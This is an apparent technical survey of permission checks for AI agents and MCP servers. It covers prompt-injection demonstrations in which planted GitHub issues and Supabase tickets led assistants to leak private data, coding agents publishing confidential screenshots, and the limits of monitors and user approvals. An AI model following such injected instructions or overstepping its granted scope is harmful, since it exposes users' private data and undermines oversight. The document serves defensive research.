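|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 | 1.0× |
| A model judges every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |
| ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 1.8× |
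| ToolFence without added permissions | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 | 1.5× |
| ToolFence without checks on argument values | 24.0% | 45.0% | 0.7 | 1.7× |

The judge let through only 1.9 points more attacks than ToolFence, though Li and colleagues give no confidence interval for the gap. The judge's clearest disadvantage was speed. Fixed permissions alone were slightly safer than either, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no defence, because the initial permissions left out steps that turned out to be necessary. Letting a model add permissions raised task completion by 8.5 points.

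A separate test counted errors on individual calls. Of 285 unauthorised calls, permissions that specified only the tool let through 89%, and the full set of rules let through five (1.75%). The system accepted all 227 legitimate calls. These figures somewhat overstate how well the rules work, because Li and colleagues added calls made at the wrong stage of a task and repeats of calls whose permission was already used up. The rules on stage and number of uses, which exist to refuse such calls, stopped 226 of the 285. All five errors came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord, so the calls met the rule that the user must have named the payee.

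So if a permission fixes the payee, a call with any other payee is always blocked. Experiments have to test whether the first model writes the right permission and whether the judge is right to add another. Both did well on AgentDojo, a standard set of injection attacks, where no attack succeeded and the completion rate for normal tasks with Qwen3-max fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. They did much worse against attacks that were spread over many records and made a harmful action look like a necessary step. Between 20% and 38% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model, partly because the judge approved permissions that were too broad.

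Judges in commercial products can be far less reliable. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* tested the automatic permission checkers of three widely used coding agents. Given only the user's original request, the checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond it, partly because the request often didn't state the limits. Approval decisions improved when the study supplied those limits, so a judge also needs someone to write down what the agent may do.

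### Permissions that run out

Limiting how often a call can be repeated requires a running count, which makes rules harder to change safely. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) show this with a small example in *Agenra*. A task may delete files A and B once each, under two permissions, the first for B and the second for A. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file. The system counts each call against the first permission that fits, so if the task deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B. It can also delete A twice, which nobody intended.

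Agenra is a policy language whose checking code is written in Lean, a programming language that supports computer-checked proofs about programs. Shivakumar and colleagues prove that no permission is used more times than its count allows, that each approval for an exact call works at most once, and that if a change to the rules passes their check, every sequence of calls that worked before still works. These results hold for any model, provided that the system handles one call at a time, tools do only what their declarations state, outside services return the same results under the old and new rules, and the Python code connecting Lean to the tools is correct.

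Shivakumar and colleagues tested their check on 51 policy changes they had written. It approved all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that didn't. It is unknown how often real changes would pass. A change that passes can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending a report from one to two preserves every sequence the old policy allowed, but it allows a second send.

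Agenra counts a permission as used before the tool runs and does not restore it if the tool fails, because a failed attempt may still have had an effect. This prevents duplicate emails and payments, but a legitimate retry after a mail server outage also needs new permission.

In trials with attacks, Qwen sent a confidential report in 15 of 20 unguarded runs and in none with Agenra. It completed the intended task in only 5 of 20 runs either way, so blocking the harmful call did not help the model complete its task.

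### Writing the rules

Agenra's own example shows how a checker can be proved correct and still enforce an incomplete policy. The task was to send the public parts of a report to a colleague named Alice. The first policy required the text to be public and the recipient to be Alice, but did not require the text to come from the report. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls that agents had proposed, this policy admitted five that a hand-written guard refused. They added a rule that the text must come out of the step that removes private fields. An attacker's text could still pass if the agent ran it through that step first, and preventing this required another rule.

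*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviewed research on enforcement and found that every mechanism it covered assumes a correct policy from a trustworthy author. None of the papers studied rules that are too broad, whether by mistake or because the author was in a hurry and narrow rules take longer to write.

Models can help write access policies, but their mistakes are easy to miss. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had Claude translate 372 access rules from English into code. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the rules produced code that passed all the automated tests. For most of the others, the model returned no code. A process that broke each rule into parts and checked the result reached 50.3%. Of eight prohibitions that both methods translated, three worked with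 the single prompt and seven with the longer process. The failed translations could compile without error and forbid nothing. In another typical mistake, a rule about "the assigned nurse" becomes a rule about any nurse, and a proxy would then enforce the wrong rule on every call.

Users may not want to write firm rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 35 people from outside the software industry set standing rules for an assistant's spending, messages, deletions and access to private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions to approvals during the task. This group blocked 40% of the actions that went beyond the assigned work, compared with 60% for people who had no standing rules and approved each action separately.

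Even a "never" rule depends on correct labels. Yan also built an MCP proxy in which a model reads each tool's name, description and input format and decides whether the tool spends, sends or deletes. On a deliberately difficult set of tools, a "never" rule missed 14% of those it should have stopped and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. When the proxy asked the user about uncertain cases, it missed 11% and wrongly blocked 7%. Uppala's experiment did not test whether its labels were correct. With labels like Yan's, a proxy could let through 0% of the calls its labels forbid and still allow one in seven of the tools that a user meant to ban.

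## GitHub and Supabase: when each call is permitted and the sequence does harm

A proxy whose tools are all labelled perfectly can still let private data out, because a sequence of calls can do harm that no single call does. Reading a private file and posting on a public page are both ordinary work for an assistant, but an assistant that reads the file and then posts can publish its contents. In 2025 researchers demonstrated this with the MCP servers of GitHub and Supabase.

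### An issue and a support ticket

GitHub keeps code in public or private repositories, and anyone with an account can report a problem in a public one by opening an "issue". Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test in which a user with both kinds of repository asked Claude Opus 4 to look at the open issues in the public one. An outsider had written a prompt injection in one of the issues. The model then read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public one, where anyone could see it. The leaked text included the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

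In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Willison (2025) discusses a similar demonstration by the security firm General Analysis. A developer asks the assistant in Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Customers write those tickets, so a ticket can contain an attacker's instructions. The assistant follows them, reads private data elsewhere in the database and writes it into a text field that the attacker can see. Supabase accepts this outline in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) and adds that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

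Both servers applied their rules correctly. The GitHub user's token covered the private repositories and the public one, and the Supabase credential let the assistant read the private data and write to the tickets. In the earlier notation, every request q was in A(s).

Willison calls the underlying conditions the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. Such a leak needs all three, so each of the vendors' settings can be assessed by which condition it removes.

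### Row-level rules and an exempt credential

Supabase's databases run on Postgres, which offers row-level security. The owner of a table attaches a condition to it, and Postgres applies the condition to every query. On a table of tickets, the condition might be that the row's customer number matches that of the logged-in customer. A customer who requests all tickets then gets only their own. The check runs inside the database, where no client can alter it.

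Some credentials, however, are exempt from row-level security. A billing job has to read every customer's rows, so Supabase provides a "service role" for such work. SailPoint's *Supabase Service Role JWT* describes the role's tokens as giving full administrative access and bypassing row-level security. The assistant in the demonstration connected with this role. Supabase objects that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which remains "fully enforced", but concedes that the server may operate with higher privileges, as it did here. Both accounts can be true because the exemption is one of the database's rules. Customers' data can therefore leak even when the database enforces every rule.

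Dropping the exemption might not have been enough either. The assistant was working for a developer, and developers can often read every table, so a condition based on the developer's identity could have allowed the same queries. A customer prompted those queries, but nothing in them shows that. A database role that can read only the tickets table would have worked, since listing tickets requires nothing else. But somebody has to set up such a role for each kind of job, and a developer who uses the assistant for everything will want one with broad access.

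Supabase had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow instructions in those results, and had experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous text. These softer measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. In September 2025 the company was planning access tokens limited to particular tools and data, and a server that would use a project's existing row-level rules. Its main advice was never to connect an agent to production data, since a database of invented customers has nothing private to leak.

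### Read-only access by role or by inspecting the query

Supabase's read-only mode, which uses a database user without write permission, would also have stopped the demonstration, because the assistant leaked the data by writing it into a ticket. A tool server could instead inspect the text of each query and pass on only those that look like reads.

A query filter and a read-only role both stop a plain command to delete rows. They differ when a query's wording doesn't reveal its effects. In Postgres, a SELECT statement, which normally reads data, can call a stored function that changes data. Suppose a company has a function that closes old tickets and returns how many it closed. A filter that accepts every SELECT statement lets the assistant call it. With a read-only role, the call normally fails when the function tries to update the table, because Postgres checks permissions as the statement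 runs. To match this, the filter would have to handle all of SQL and keep up with every function in the database, making it far too large to meet Anderson's requirement that a check be small enough to test completely.

A read-only role can still change data if it may call a function whose author set it to run with the owner's permissions instead of the caller's, which is the same problem as with Hardy's compiler. An administrator therefore has to review which functions the role may call as well as which tables it may read.

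Inspecting queries is still useful for limits that roles don't express well, such as a cap on the number of rows returned. In an online discussion also titled *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, one commenter considered restricting an assistant to approved query patterns but thought row-level security would be better. That preference seems right, with query filters used in addition to roles.

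Neither method keeps private rows out of the model's context. If the assistant can also send email or open web pages, it can leak the rows without writing to the database. Supabase says prompt injection remains its main concern even in read-only mode.

### What GitHub's settings remove

Invariant Labs recommends limiting the agent to the repositories it needs. If the agent's token covers only the public repository, GitHub refuses requests to read the private ones, whatever the model has read. Tasks that need both kinds of repository remain exposed. GitHub's older "classic" tokens can't be limited this way because they set permissions by type of operation across all the repositories a user can reach. GitHub (2026) announced in January that its MCP server now detects what a classic token permits and hides tools that need other permissions, but this doesn't limit which repositories the agent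 can reach.

Read-only mode excludes every tool that makes changes, even if the user has enabled the group the tool belongs to, according to GitHub's configuration guide. With this mode on, the model in Invariant's test could still have read the private repositories, but it could not have opened the public pull request that exposed their contents. Only about 17 per cent of users turn it on, according to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog.

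It also covers only one server. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that GitHub Agentic Workflows, which run agents automatically when something happens in a repository, read through a read-only server and write through a separate one. The writing server holds the agent's changes until the agent has finished, then checks their type and number and removes secrets. Even so, SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that researchers got such a workflow to post part of a private repository in a public comment by opening an issue. The workflow was allowed to post comments, and this was a comment even though it contained private documentation.

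GitHub's server can also filter out what outsiders write. In "lockdown mode" (GitHub, 2025), it hides text in public repositories from the model if the writer lacks push access, which is permission to change the code. If the model requests an outsider's issue, it gets an error, and outsiders' comments disappear from lists. This would have hidden the malicious issue in Invariant's test, along with every honest bug report from an outsider. The user had asked about open issues, so the filter could have removed much of what they wanted to see. In its guide, GitHub lists sorting issues and detecting spam among the tasks for which people may need to turn the mode off. Lockdown mode doesn't block text from a collaborator's hijacked account, and it doesn't apply to private repositories. A separate filter, on by default, removes invisible characters and other hidden text but leaves visible instructions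 in place.

In March 2026, GitHub replaced automatic lockdown in Agentic Workflows with graded trust levels, according to its *Weekly Update* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its servers removes items below a chosen level before the model receives them. In public repositories the default level is "approved", which admits owners, members and collaborators. A maintainer who has read an outsider's issue, such as a bug report, can promote it with a label so that the agent can work on it. But according to GitHub's documentation, the default rule covers all repositories the token can reach, including private ones, unless the workflow's author narrows it.

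GitHub also blocks passwords and access keys in what the assistant writes to public repositories. These have recognisable formats, unlike a salary or a plan to emigrate.

### What a single server cannot know

A server receives the same authenticated request to read a private repository whether the user wanted it or a stranger's issue prompted it. The server has no access to the conversation, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

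A sequence of permitted calls can do harm even when there is no malicious text to find. In September 2026 Glow's *PixelLeak* reported more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages, published by coding agents working for developers at over 300 organisations. The developers had asked for something like before-and-after screenshots of their changes. Heaton (2026) explains in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that GitHub's command-line program could not attach an image to a pull request, so the agents created new public repositories, uploaded the screenshots and linked to them from the private pull request. People create public repositories every day, and lockdown mode had no outsider's text to remove. GitHub received every call, but it had no record that the images were confidential because they came from the developers' own machines.

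The problem grows when an assistant uses several servers. For example, it might read a customer list through Supabase's server and paste it into a public issue through GitHub's. Both calls are permitted, but neither server receives the other's call. The Model Context Protocol post concludes that risk belongs to the session, not to any single server.

In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the read and the write went through the same GitHub server, so a server that kept a record of the read could have refused the write. Invariant's argument that GitHub cannot fix the problem with changes to its server is therefore too strong for this case. The difficulty is deciding what to attach the record to. If the server attaches it to the access token, a user who reads a private repository in the morning may be unable to post an unrelated public comment in the afternoon. Attaching it to a session that the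 client defines would let the client avoid the restriction by starting a new session. Such a record also would not have caught the screenshots, because GitHub never supplied them.

### Checkers that remember

The simplest rule that takes earlier calls into account is Invariant's, which bars an agent that has used one repository from using another in the same session. A proxy can enforce this rule without interpreting any text, and the rule would have blocked the demonstrated attack. It would also stop an agent from changing a program in one repository and its documentation in another.

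Information-flow control is more flexible. Data carry labels for how secret and how trustworthy they are, and a checker compares the labels at each call. Microsoft is developing this approach for agents too. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* gives the rules for GitHub's version. Let S(a) be the agent's set of secrecy tags and S(r) the set belonging to a resource, such as a repository. Then

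- the agent may read r only if S(r) ⊆ S(a);
- the agent may write to r only if S(a) ⊆ S(r).

A private repository called Payroll has the tag "payroll", and a public repository has no tags. An agent with the tag can read Payroll but cannot write to the public repository, because {payroll} is not a subset of the empty set. An agent without the tag can write to the public repository but cannot read Payroll, so no agent can do both. The check does not depend on whether a text looks suspicious. Trust labels work in the opposite direction, in that an agent can read only items at or above its minimum level.

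The drawback is that the rule depends on what the agent may have read, not on what it writes, so an agent with the payroll tag cannot even announce publicly that it has corrected a typo.

At the time of GitHub Next's post, the system enforced only the trust labels. It recorded secrecy but did not act on it, and GitHub Next acknowledged that the filter could not prevent leaks from one repository to another. By July 2026 the gateway's specification restricted flows from private to public places by default. GitHub's *feat: implement private-to-public-flows* (2026), a code change merged on 12 July, lets a workflow's author exempt particular servers or turn the restriction off entirely. In strict mode the compiler does not let the author turn it off entirely but still accepts a list of exempt servers, according to a related change from GitHub (2026).

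The gateway can give each server that writes data a list of the secrecy tags it accepts. For a workflow confined to one private repository, GitHub's documentation specifies that repository's tag. For a workflow that may read "all" repositories, it specifies a wildcard that accepts every tag. Checking tags against the list then blocks nothing, so protection has to come from a rule about whether the destination is public.

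Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, put the memory in the client instead. Their program, ConLeash, summarises each call by where its data come from, where they go, how sensitive they are and what the call changes. It allows calls inside a boundary that the user has already approved and asks the user about the others. Users can also set absolute rules, such as never sending files from outside a project folder to external recipients. ConLeash tracks sensitive data through intermediate steps, so it still treats a sensitive file as sensitive if the file is compressed before being emailed. In 50 real agent sessions with 1,435 tool calls, it detected 278 of the 291 calls that crossed a boundary. A tool server can't rely on this protection, because another client can call it without ConLeash.

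### The Cumulative Consent Ledger as a gate

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) measures how much the memory contributes. It starts with a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A planted note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then proposes to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

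Their system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, has a monitor and a review screen. The monitor records the calls the agent actually makes and their effects, and ignores the agent's description of them. For each file it keeps a set of ancestors. If L(z) is the recorded ancestry of file z, and the agent writes a new file z′ after reading z₁ to zₖ, then

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

The new file inherits every ancestor, even if the agent copied nothing from some of them. In the invoice case, a legitimate summary also comes from the raw rows, so the monitor considers how the agent made the file as well as its ancestry. It then compares the effect of the proposed action with the user's original restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". When used as a gate, it blocks violations and unknowns.

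Hossain and colleagues tested the gate without human reviewers on 24 pairs of attacks and matching harmless tasks, none of which they had used in development. The agents ran on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. When the system approved everything, the agents carried out a forbidden action in 110 of 240 attack runs and completed 214 of 240 harmless tasks. With the gate, they carried out a forbidden action in 13 attack runs and completed 206 harmless tasks.

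They then removed parts of the monitor, using the Llama agent. "Cumulative" violations are those that only earlier steps reveal.

| Monitor | Cumulative violations detected (of 80) | Attack runs with a forbidden action (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 | 6 |
| Without links between files and their sources | 48 | 18 |
| Without memory of earlier steps | 16 | 31 |
| Without the user's restriction | 30 | 27 |
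| With an incomplete record of events | 51 | 8 |

Without memory, the monitor detected only a fifth of the cumulative violations. A better rule for individual calls could not close much of that gap, because the evidence is in the earlier steps. Without the user's restriction, detection fell almost as much and false alerts tripled, from 5 to 15 of 120 harmless cases.

The tests used small models and scripted attacks, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about the agents people use in late 2026. Attacks adapted to the monitor also did better. The monitor detected 60 of 80, and forbidden actions occurred in 12 of 120 runs. The differences between versions of the monitor are more informative because the versions faced the same kinds of test.

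### The same record on a review screen

In the test of the review screen, 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media decided whether to approve agents' requests. Each used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's restriction. The basic prompt briefly described the next action, a second screen added its exact arguments, and a third also showed the user's restriction and a chronological log of all earlier events. The ledger screen gave the same facts as the log but also described their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and linked to the supporting events. It didn't tell reviewers whether this broke the restriction.

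| Screen | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form. The ledger did better than the log by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95 per cent credible interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so arranging the facts may have made no difference. On requests whose problem depended on several steps, reviewers with either screen approved 7 of 30. A single sentence may compress such a chain of steps too much.

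The gate did better than the reviewers. In a separate test on 120 forbidden requests, the monitor classed 107 as violations and 6 as unknown, so a gate would have let through 7. People with the ledger screen approved 29 of 120. The two tests used different requests, and the statements on the reviewers' screen were correct by design, an advantage real reviewers would lack. If the monitor misses a violation in practice, its summary may reassure the reviewer. Real reviewers also see forbidden requests far less than half the time, which makes it easier to approve out of habit. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the gate decide the cases the record settles and sending the unknowns to a person, with the missing evidence pointed out.

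### Who keeps the history

All of this depends on a recorder that the agent cannot alter and that covers every tool the agent uses. When Hossain and colleagues withheld some events, blocking unknown cases kept forbidden actions rare, but the agent completed only 76.7 per cent of harmless tasks.

A tool server can keep such a history only for calls that pass through it. In the invoice example, the decisive step is copying rows into a file, which may happen on the machine where the agent runs, without a call to any server. A gateway that holds the servers' credentials, like the proxy Millstone and colleagues built, can record calls to all of them and prevent the agent from bypassing it, but it also misses local steps unless the machine reports them. The client application is best placed to record everything. If it keeps the history in ordinary code that the model cannot change, this protects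 the user from the model's mistakes. The tool server, however, still has only the client's statement that the sequence is permitted.

Whoever keeps the ledger can read information that MCP's designers wanted to keep from individual servers. A company may accept this for its own staff and run the recorder and the gateway itself. Someone who connects a private mailbox, a bank and a clinic has good reason to keep the ledger on their own device, but the bank then has to decide whether to allow each payment without seeing the ledger.

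## How the Model Context Protocol lets a server ask the user for confirmation

A server that can't see the conversation can still ask the user a question before it acts. MCP's term for this is elicitation. For example, a file store that receives a request to delete a folder can reply with a question, which the client shows to the user before returning the answer. Because the answer normally comes back through the client, how far the server can rely on it depends on how the server asks and what it checks afterwards.

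### Who has to ask and who has to check

MCP makes the host, the application that runs the model, responsible for consent. According to the specification's overview, "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but MCP "itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A host can send the same valid tool call without asking the user.

The duty is also weaker than it sounds, because its "must" is in lower case and the specification's requirement words are binding only in capitals. The Model Context Protocol's detailed rules for tools do use capitals. Clients SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and SHOULD show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server. Servers MUST validate all inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their output. A client with a good reason can therefore skip the confirmation and still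 comply, but a server can't skip access control.

This division roughly matches the information each side has. For the folder of drafts, the server can check that the token permits deletion, that the folder exists and that the day's deletions are within its limit. The specification doesn't require the server to ask the user anything, so a server without a deletion limit could delete all 400 files in one call and still comply.

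### Deleting the drafts folder, message by message

Before the revision of 28 July 2026, a server could send its question while the original call stayed open. The reply had to reach the same running copy of the server, which is awkward for a service that spreads its traffic over many copies. Now the server ends the call with a question, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. MCP's name for this is multi round-trip requests.

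In the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), Supabase's head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, said that elicitation had been hard to support because Supabase's server keeps no state between requests. Supabase's confirm_cost tool leaves it to the model to confirm the cost of a new project with the user. Because of the change, Supabase now wants the tools themselves to ask the user, both about that cost and before running queries that would delete data.

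Suppose the model has turned "clear out old drafts" into a call to delete the whole folder. Leaving out some routine metadata, the client sends:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "delete_folder",
              "arguments": { "folder": "Drafts" } } }
```

The server counts the files and replies without deleting anything:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1,
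  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "ask_delete": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Permanently delete the folder Drafts and its 400 files?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "confirmed": { "type": "boolean" } },
            "required": ["confirmed"] } } } },
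    "requestState": "kX93..." } }
```

The client shows the question to the user, who ticks the box and submits the form. The client then repeats the call under a new ID:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "delete_folder",
              "arguments": { "folder": "Drafts" },
              "inputResponses": {
                "ask_delete": { "action": "accept",
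                                "content": { "confirmed": true } } },
              "requestState": "kX93..." } }
```

The server deletes the folder and returns an ordinary result.

### What "accept" means in form mode

Having the server ask the user is better than letting the model add "confirmed: true" to its first call. The server writes the question from its own data, so the question includes the number 400 even if the model never looked inside the folder. In a well-built client, ordinary code collects the answer without involving the model.

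A form can also offer choices. Before deleting files, the server could list "all 400 files", "only the 60 drafts more than a year old" and "nothing". If the model had misread the request, the user could then correct the mistake, whereas a yes-or-no question would only let them stop the deletion. But the server doesn't have the user's original words, so it has to guess which alternatives to offer.

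The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* defines three actions. "Accept" means that the user submitted the form, "decline" that they refused, and "cancel" that they dismissed the question without choosing, for instance by closing the window. A user who leaves the "confirmed" box unticked and presses Submit also produces "accept", so the server has to check that field as well. Clients should pre-fill any default values in the form, so if a server sets "confirmed" to true by default, a user could give approval by carelessly pressing Submit.

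Even when the server handles all this correctly, it has only the client's report that the user consented. The "accept" comes from the client, over the same kind of connection and with the same access token as any other message. Clients must show which server sent the request, offer a clear way to decline and let users review their answers before sending them, but nothing in the retry shows whether the client did so. In the earlier notation, c is now in a different field of the message, but the client still sets it.

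### Protecting requestState

The server has to keep track of what it asked until the client retries the request. It can put this information in requestState, a string that the client must return unchanged, so that any copy of the server can complete the request. Because the client holds this string, Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires servers to treat a returned requestState as input that an attacker may control.

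*Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives an example in which the notes record, in readable form, that the server is at step 1 of deleting three files. If the client changes the step and the list of files, the server resumes as though the user had already agreed, and deletes different files.

To prevent this, the server can attach an authentication code

t = MAC(k, m),

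computed from the notes m and a secret key k that only the server's copies hold. When the notes come back, the server computes the code again and rejects them if the two codes differ. The specification requires protection of this kind whenever the notes can influence permissions, access to resources or the server's decisions. Encryption can hide the notes as well. Base64, a common way of packing data into text, does neither, because anyone can decode it and encode something different.

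A valid code shows only that the server wrote the notes at some point. For a deletion, the notes should contain

m = (u, x, H(q), n),

where u is the user identified by the access token, x is an expiry time, H(q) is a digest (a short fingerprint) of the tool's name and arguments, and n is a random number for this one approval. The specification recommends the first three. Körbächer advises adding a number such as n for destructive operations.

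| What the server receives | What makes it refuse |
|---|---|
| Notes that the client has altered | The authentication code |
| Alice's notes with Bob's access token | The user, u |
| Notes from yesterday | The expiry time, x |
| Notes for Drafts with a call to delete Contracts | The digest, H(q) |
| The same valid retry for a second time | A record on the server that n has been used |

The server can make the first four checks with its key, the returned notes and the current request. A repeated retry is identical to the first, so the server can recognise it only by keeping a record. The July revision lets servers work without storing state between requests, but a server that deletes things still has to store this record.

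These checks protect the server's question but not the user's answer, which the client puts in inputResponses after the server has sealed its notes. Valid notes show that the server recently sent this user's client a question about this deletion, but a client can add "accept" without asking anyone and still pass every check in the table.

The official Python SDK for MCP does much of this by default. Its guide, Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, explains that the standard server encrypts and authenticates the notes and ties them to the user, the tool and its arguments, with a time limit of 600 seconds per round. But the SDK's low-level server protects nothing until the developer adds the code for it. And if a separate proxy handles logins, the user check does nothing unless the developer supplies the user's identity another way. The guide doesn't list single use among the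 protections.

The SDK also ties each answer to the exact wording of the question, provided the question was declared through the SDK's standard mechanism. If the wording has changed by the time the answer arrives, the server asks again. The guide warns developers against putting live figures in a question, because the server may then keep asking until the client stops, by default after ten rounds. This behaviour is useful for the drafts folder, because adding files while the user is deciding changes the number in the question and voids the approval. Replacing one file with another would not void it, because the number would stay the same.

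### Answering on the server's own page

In URL mode, the server returns a web address instead of a form, and the user answers on the server's own page. The specification requires this mode for passwords, access keys and payment credentials, which must not pass through the client. A "yes" to a deletion is not a secret of that kind, so a server may ask for it with a form. A password therefore gets more protection than consent does, although a false "yes" can lead to the deletion of 400 of the user's files.

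A server could use URL mode for the drafts folder as follows.

1. It stores a record of the proposed deletion, with the user, the folder and its version, the number of files and an expiry time. It returns an address containing a random identifier for that record.
2. The client shows the user the full address and asks whether to open it. If the user agrees, the client opens the page in a browser window whose contents neither the client nor the model can inspect.
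3. The server checks that the person signed in on the page is the user whose token came with the tool call.
4. The page describes the deletion from the stored record. The user presses a button to approve or refuse, and the server saves the decision.
5. The client repeats the tool call, and the server looks up the decision before acting.

In this mode, the client's "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page. The client may send it while the user is still reading, or before the page has loaded. The server then has to wait or reply again that it needs input. It can't learn the outcome from requestState alone, because it wrote that state before the user decided.

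Loading the page should not count as approval either. The specification forbids clients from fetching the address in advance, but the server cannot enforce that rule, and link previewers and email scanners also load pages without anyone reading them. These programs could trigger the deletion if it started when the page loaded, so the page should have a separate button for approving it.

The identity check in step 3 is mandatory. In the specification's example, Alice starts a request that needs access to an outside account, then gets Bob to open the link. Bob believes he is connecting his own account, but if the server doesn't compare the two identities, it attaches Bob's account to Alice's session. If the request were to delete files, skipping the check would let Bob approve deleting Alice's. The server can prevent both by comparing the user in the access token with the user in the browser's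 login session. An email address supplied by the client is not enough, since the client can supply anyone's.

The address must not log the user in automatically, because a malicious client could open it and act as that user. With these checks in place, URL mode can provide verified consent, since the user's browser sends the decision straight to the server. But the server cannot check that the client opened the page in a separate browser. An assistant that controls the user's logged-in browser could press the button itself, as Hossen's browser assistant did.

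URL mode is also slower for users, who have to leave the conversation and perhaps sign in. The delay seems reasonable before a permanent deletion but excessive for moving one file to the bin.

### Clients that cannot ask, and clients that answer for the user

Elicitation is optional for clients. In each request, the client declares whether it supports elicitation and in which modes, and a server must not send a question that the client hasn't declared support for. An empty declaration means the client supports only form mode.

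Körbächer recommends that the server refuse cleanly when a destructive operation requires asking the user a question that the client cannot handle. If the server deleted the folder anyway, a client could avoid the safeguard by declaring no support for the question. Falling back from URL mode to a form is a less obvious mistake. For any client that leaves URL mode out of its declaration, the server would then rely on the client's report of the user's consent instead of verifying it.

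Refusal makes the tool useless in older clients. The server can instead offer those clients an operation that needs no confirmation, such as moving the folder to a bin where it stays for 30 days. This is better than adding a "confirmed" argument, which some developers will be tempted to do.

Other clients support elicitation but answer without asking anyone. The Python SDK passes each question to a function that the client's developer supplies. In the guide's examples, this function returns "accept" with a fixed answer, the region "eu-west-1". This is useful for demonstrating the code, and automated tests need something similar. But a developer who copies the example into a real application and forgets to replace the function has a client that accepts every request.

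The mistake could go unnoticed for a long time. The SDK handles the question, the answer and the retry internally, so the code that called the tool receives only the final result. The server receives a well-formed "accept" with valid notes. A very fast reply might arouse suspicion, but reply time isn't reliable evidence either way.

A company may deliberately automate the answers, for example when an assistant clears temporary files overnight and nobody is awake to respond. In that case, a standing permission on the server for those particular files is the honest arrangement, because an automatic "accept" records an approval that no user gave and would also accept any other request the server sends.

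### One question for two different payments

A real person can answer a question without learning what they are approving. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested form mode in version 2.3.0 of the Python SDK. They had defined 12 ways an approval can fail. Three occurred in full, one occurred in part, and eight didn't apply to elicitation.

In one test, a server proposed two payments, one of 10 to one account and one of 10,000 to another. It sent byte-identical confirmation questions for both, and both payments went through after "accept". In another test, the question contained text made to look like trusted labels, while the tool paid a different account. The SDK also passed on a message containing hundreds of blank characters and a control character that reverses text direction, which could hide part of a question or change how it reads.

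Kodathala and colleagues present these as findings about the design, not as vulnerabilities in deployed services. The SDK delivered the server's text, as it is supposed to. The first failure happened because the question didn't include the amount or the account. "Delete the selected folder?" would have the same fault, because the user would see the same question whether the selected folder was Drafts or Contracts.

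A digest in requestState can prove that the retry is for the same 10,000 payment as the original call, but the user may have approved it believing it was for 10. The partial failure in the tests was that the form's answer is not tied to any particular effect. As with approval on a phone, the server has to write the question from the request it will execute.

The server should also make hidden characters visible. Arguments often contain text from the model or a document, so even a carefully written question can include a misleading payee name. The client can display the tool's inputs separately, as the specification recommends, so that the user can compare them with the question, though this makes the screen longer.

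In a wider audit of ten agent tools, Kodathala and colleagues found that the SDK prevented changes to a call's arguments after approval, because the arguments stayed on the server. In the multi round-trip design, the client resends the arguments, and the SDK's digest check rejects any that have changed. But the SDK didn't limit how many approval requests could arrive in one run. A model that keeps retrying a refused deletion could wear the user down until they accept. A server can prevent this by counting refusals and pausing further requests for a while.

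### A retry that runs twice

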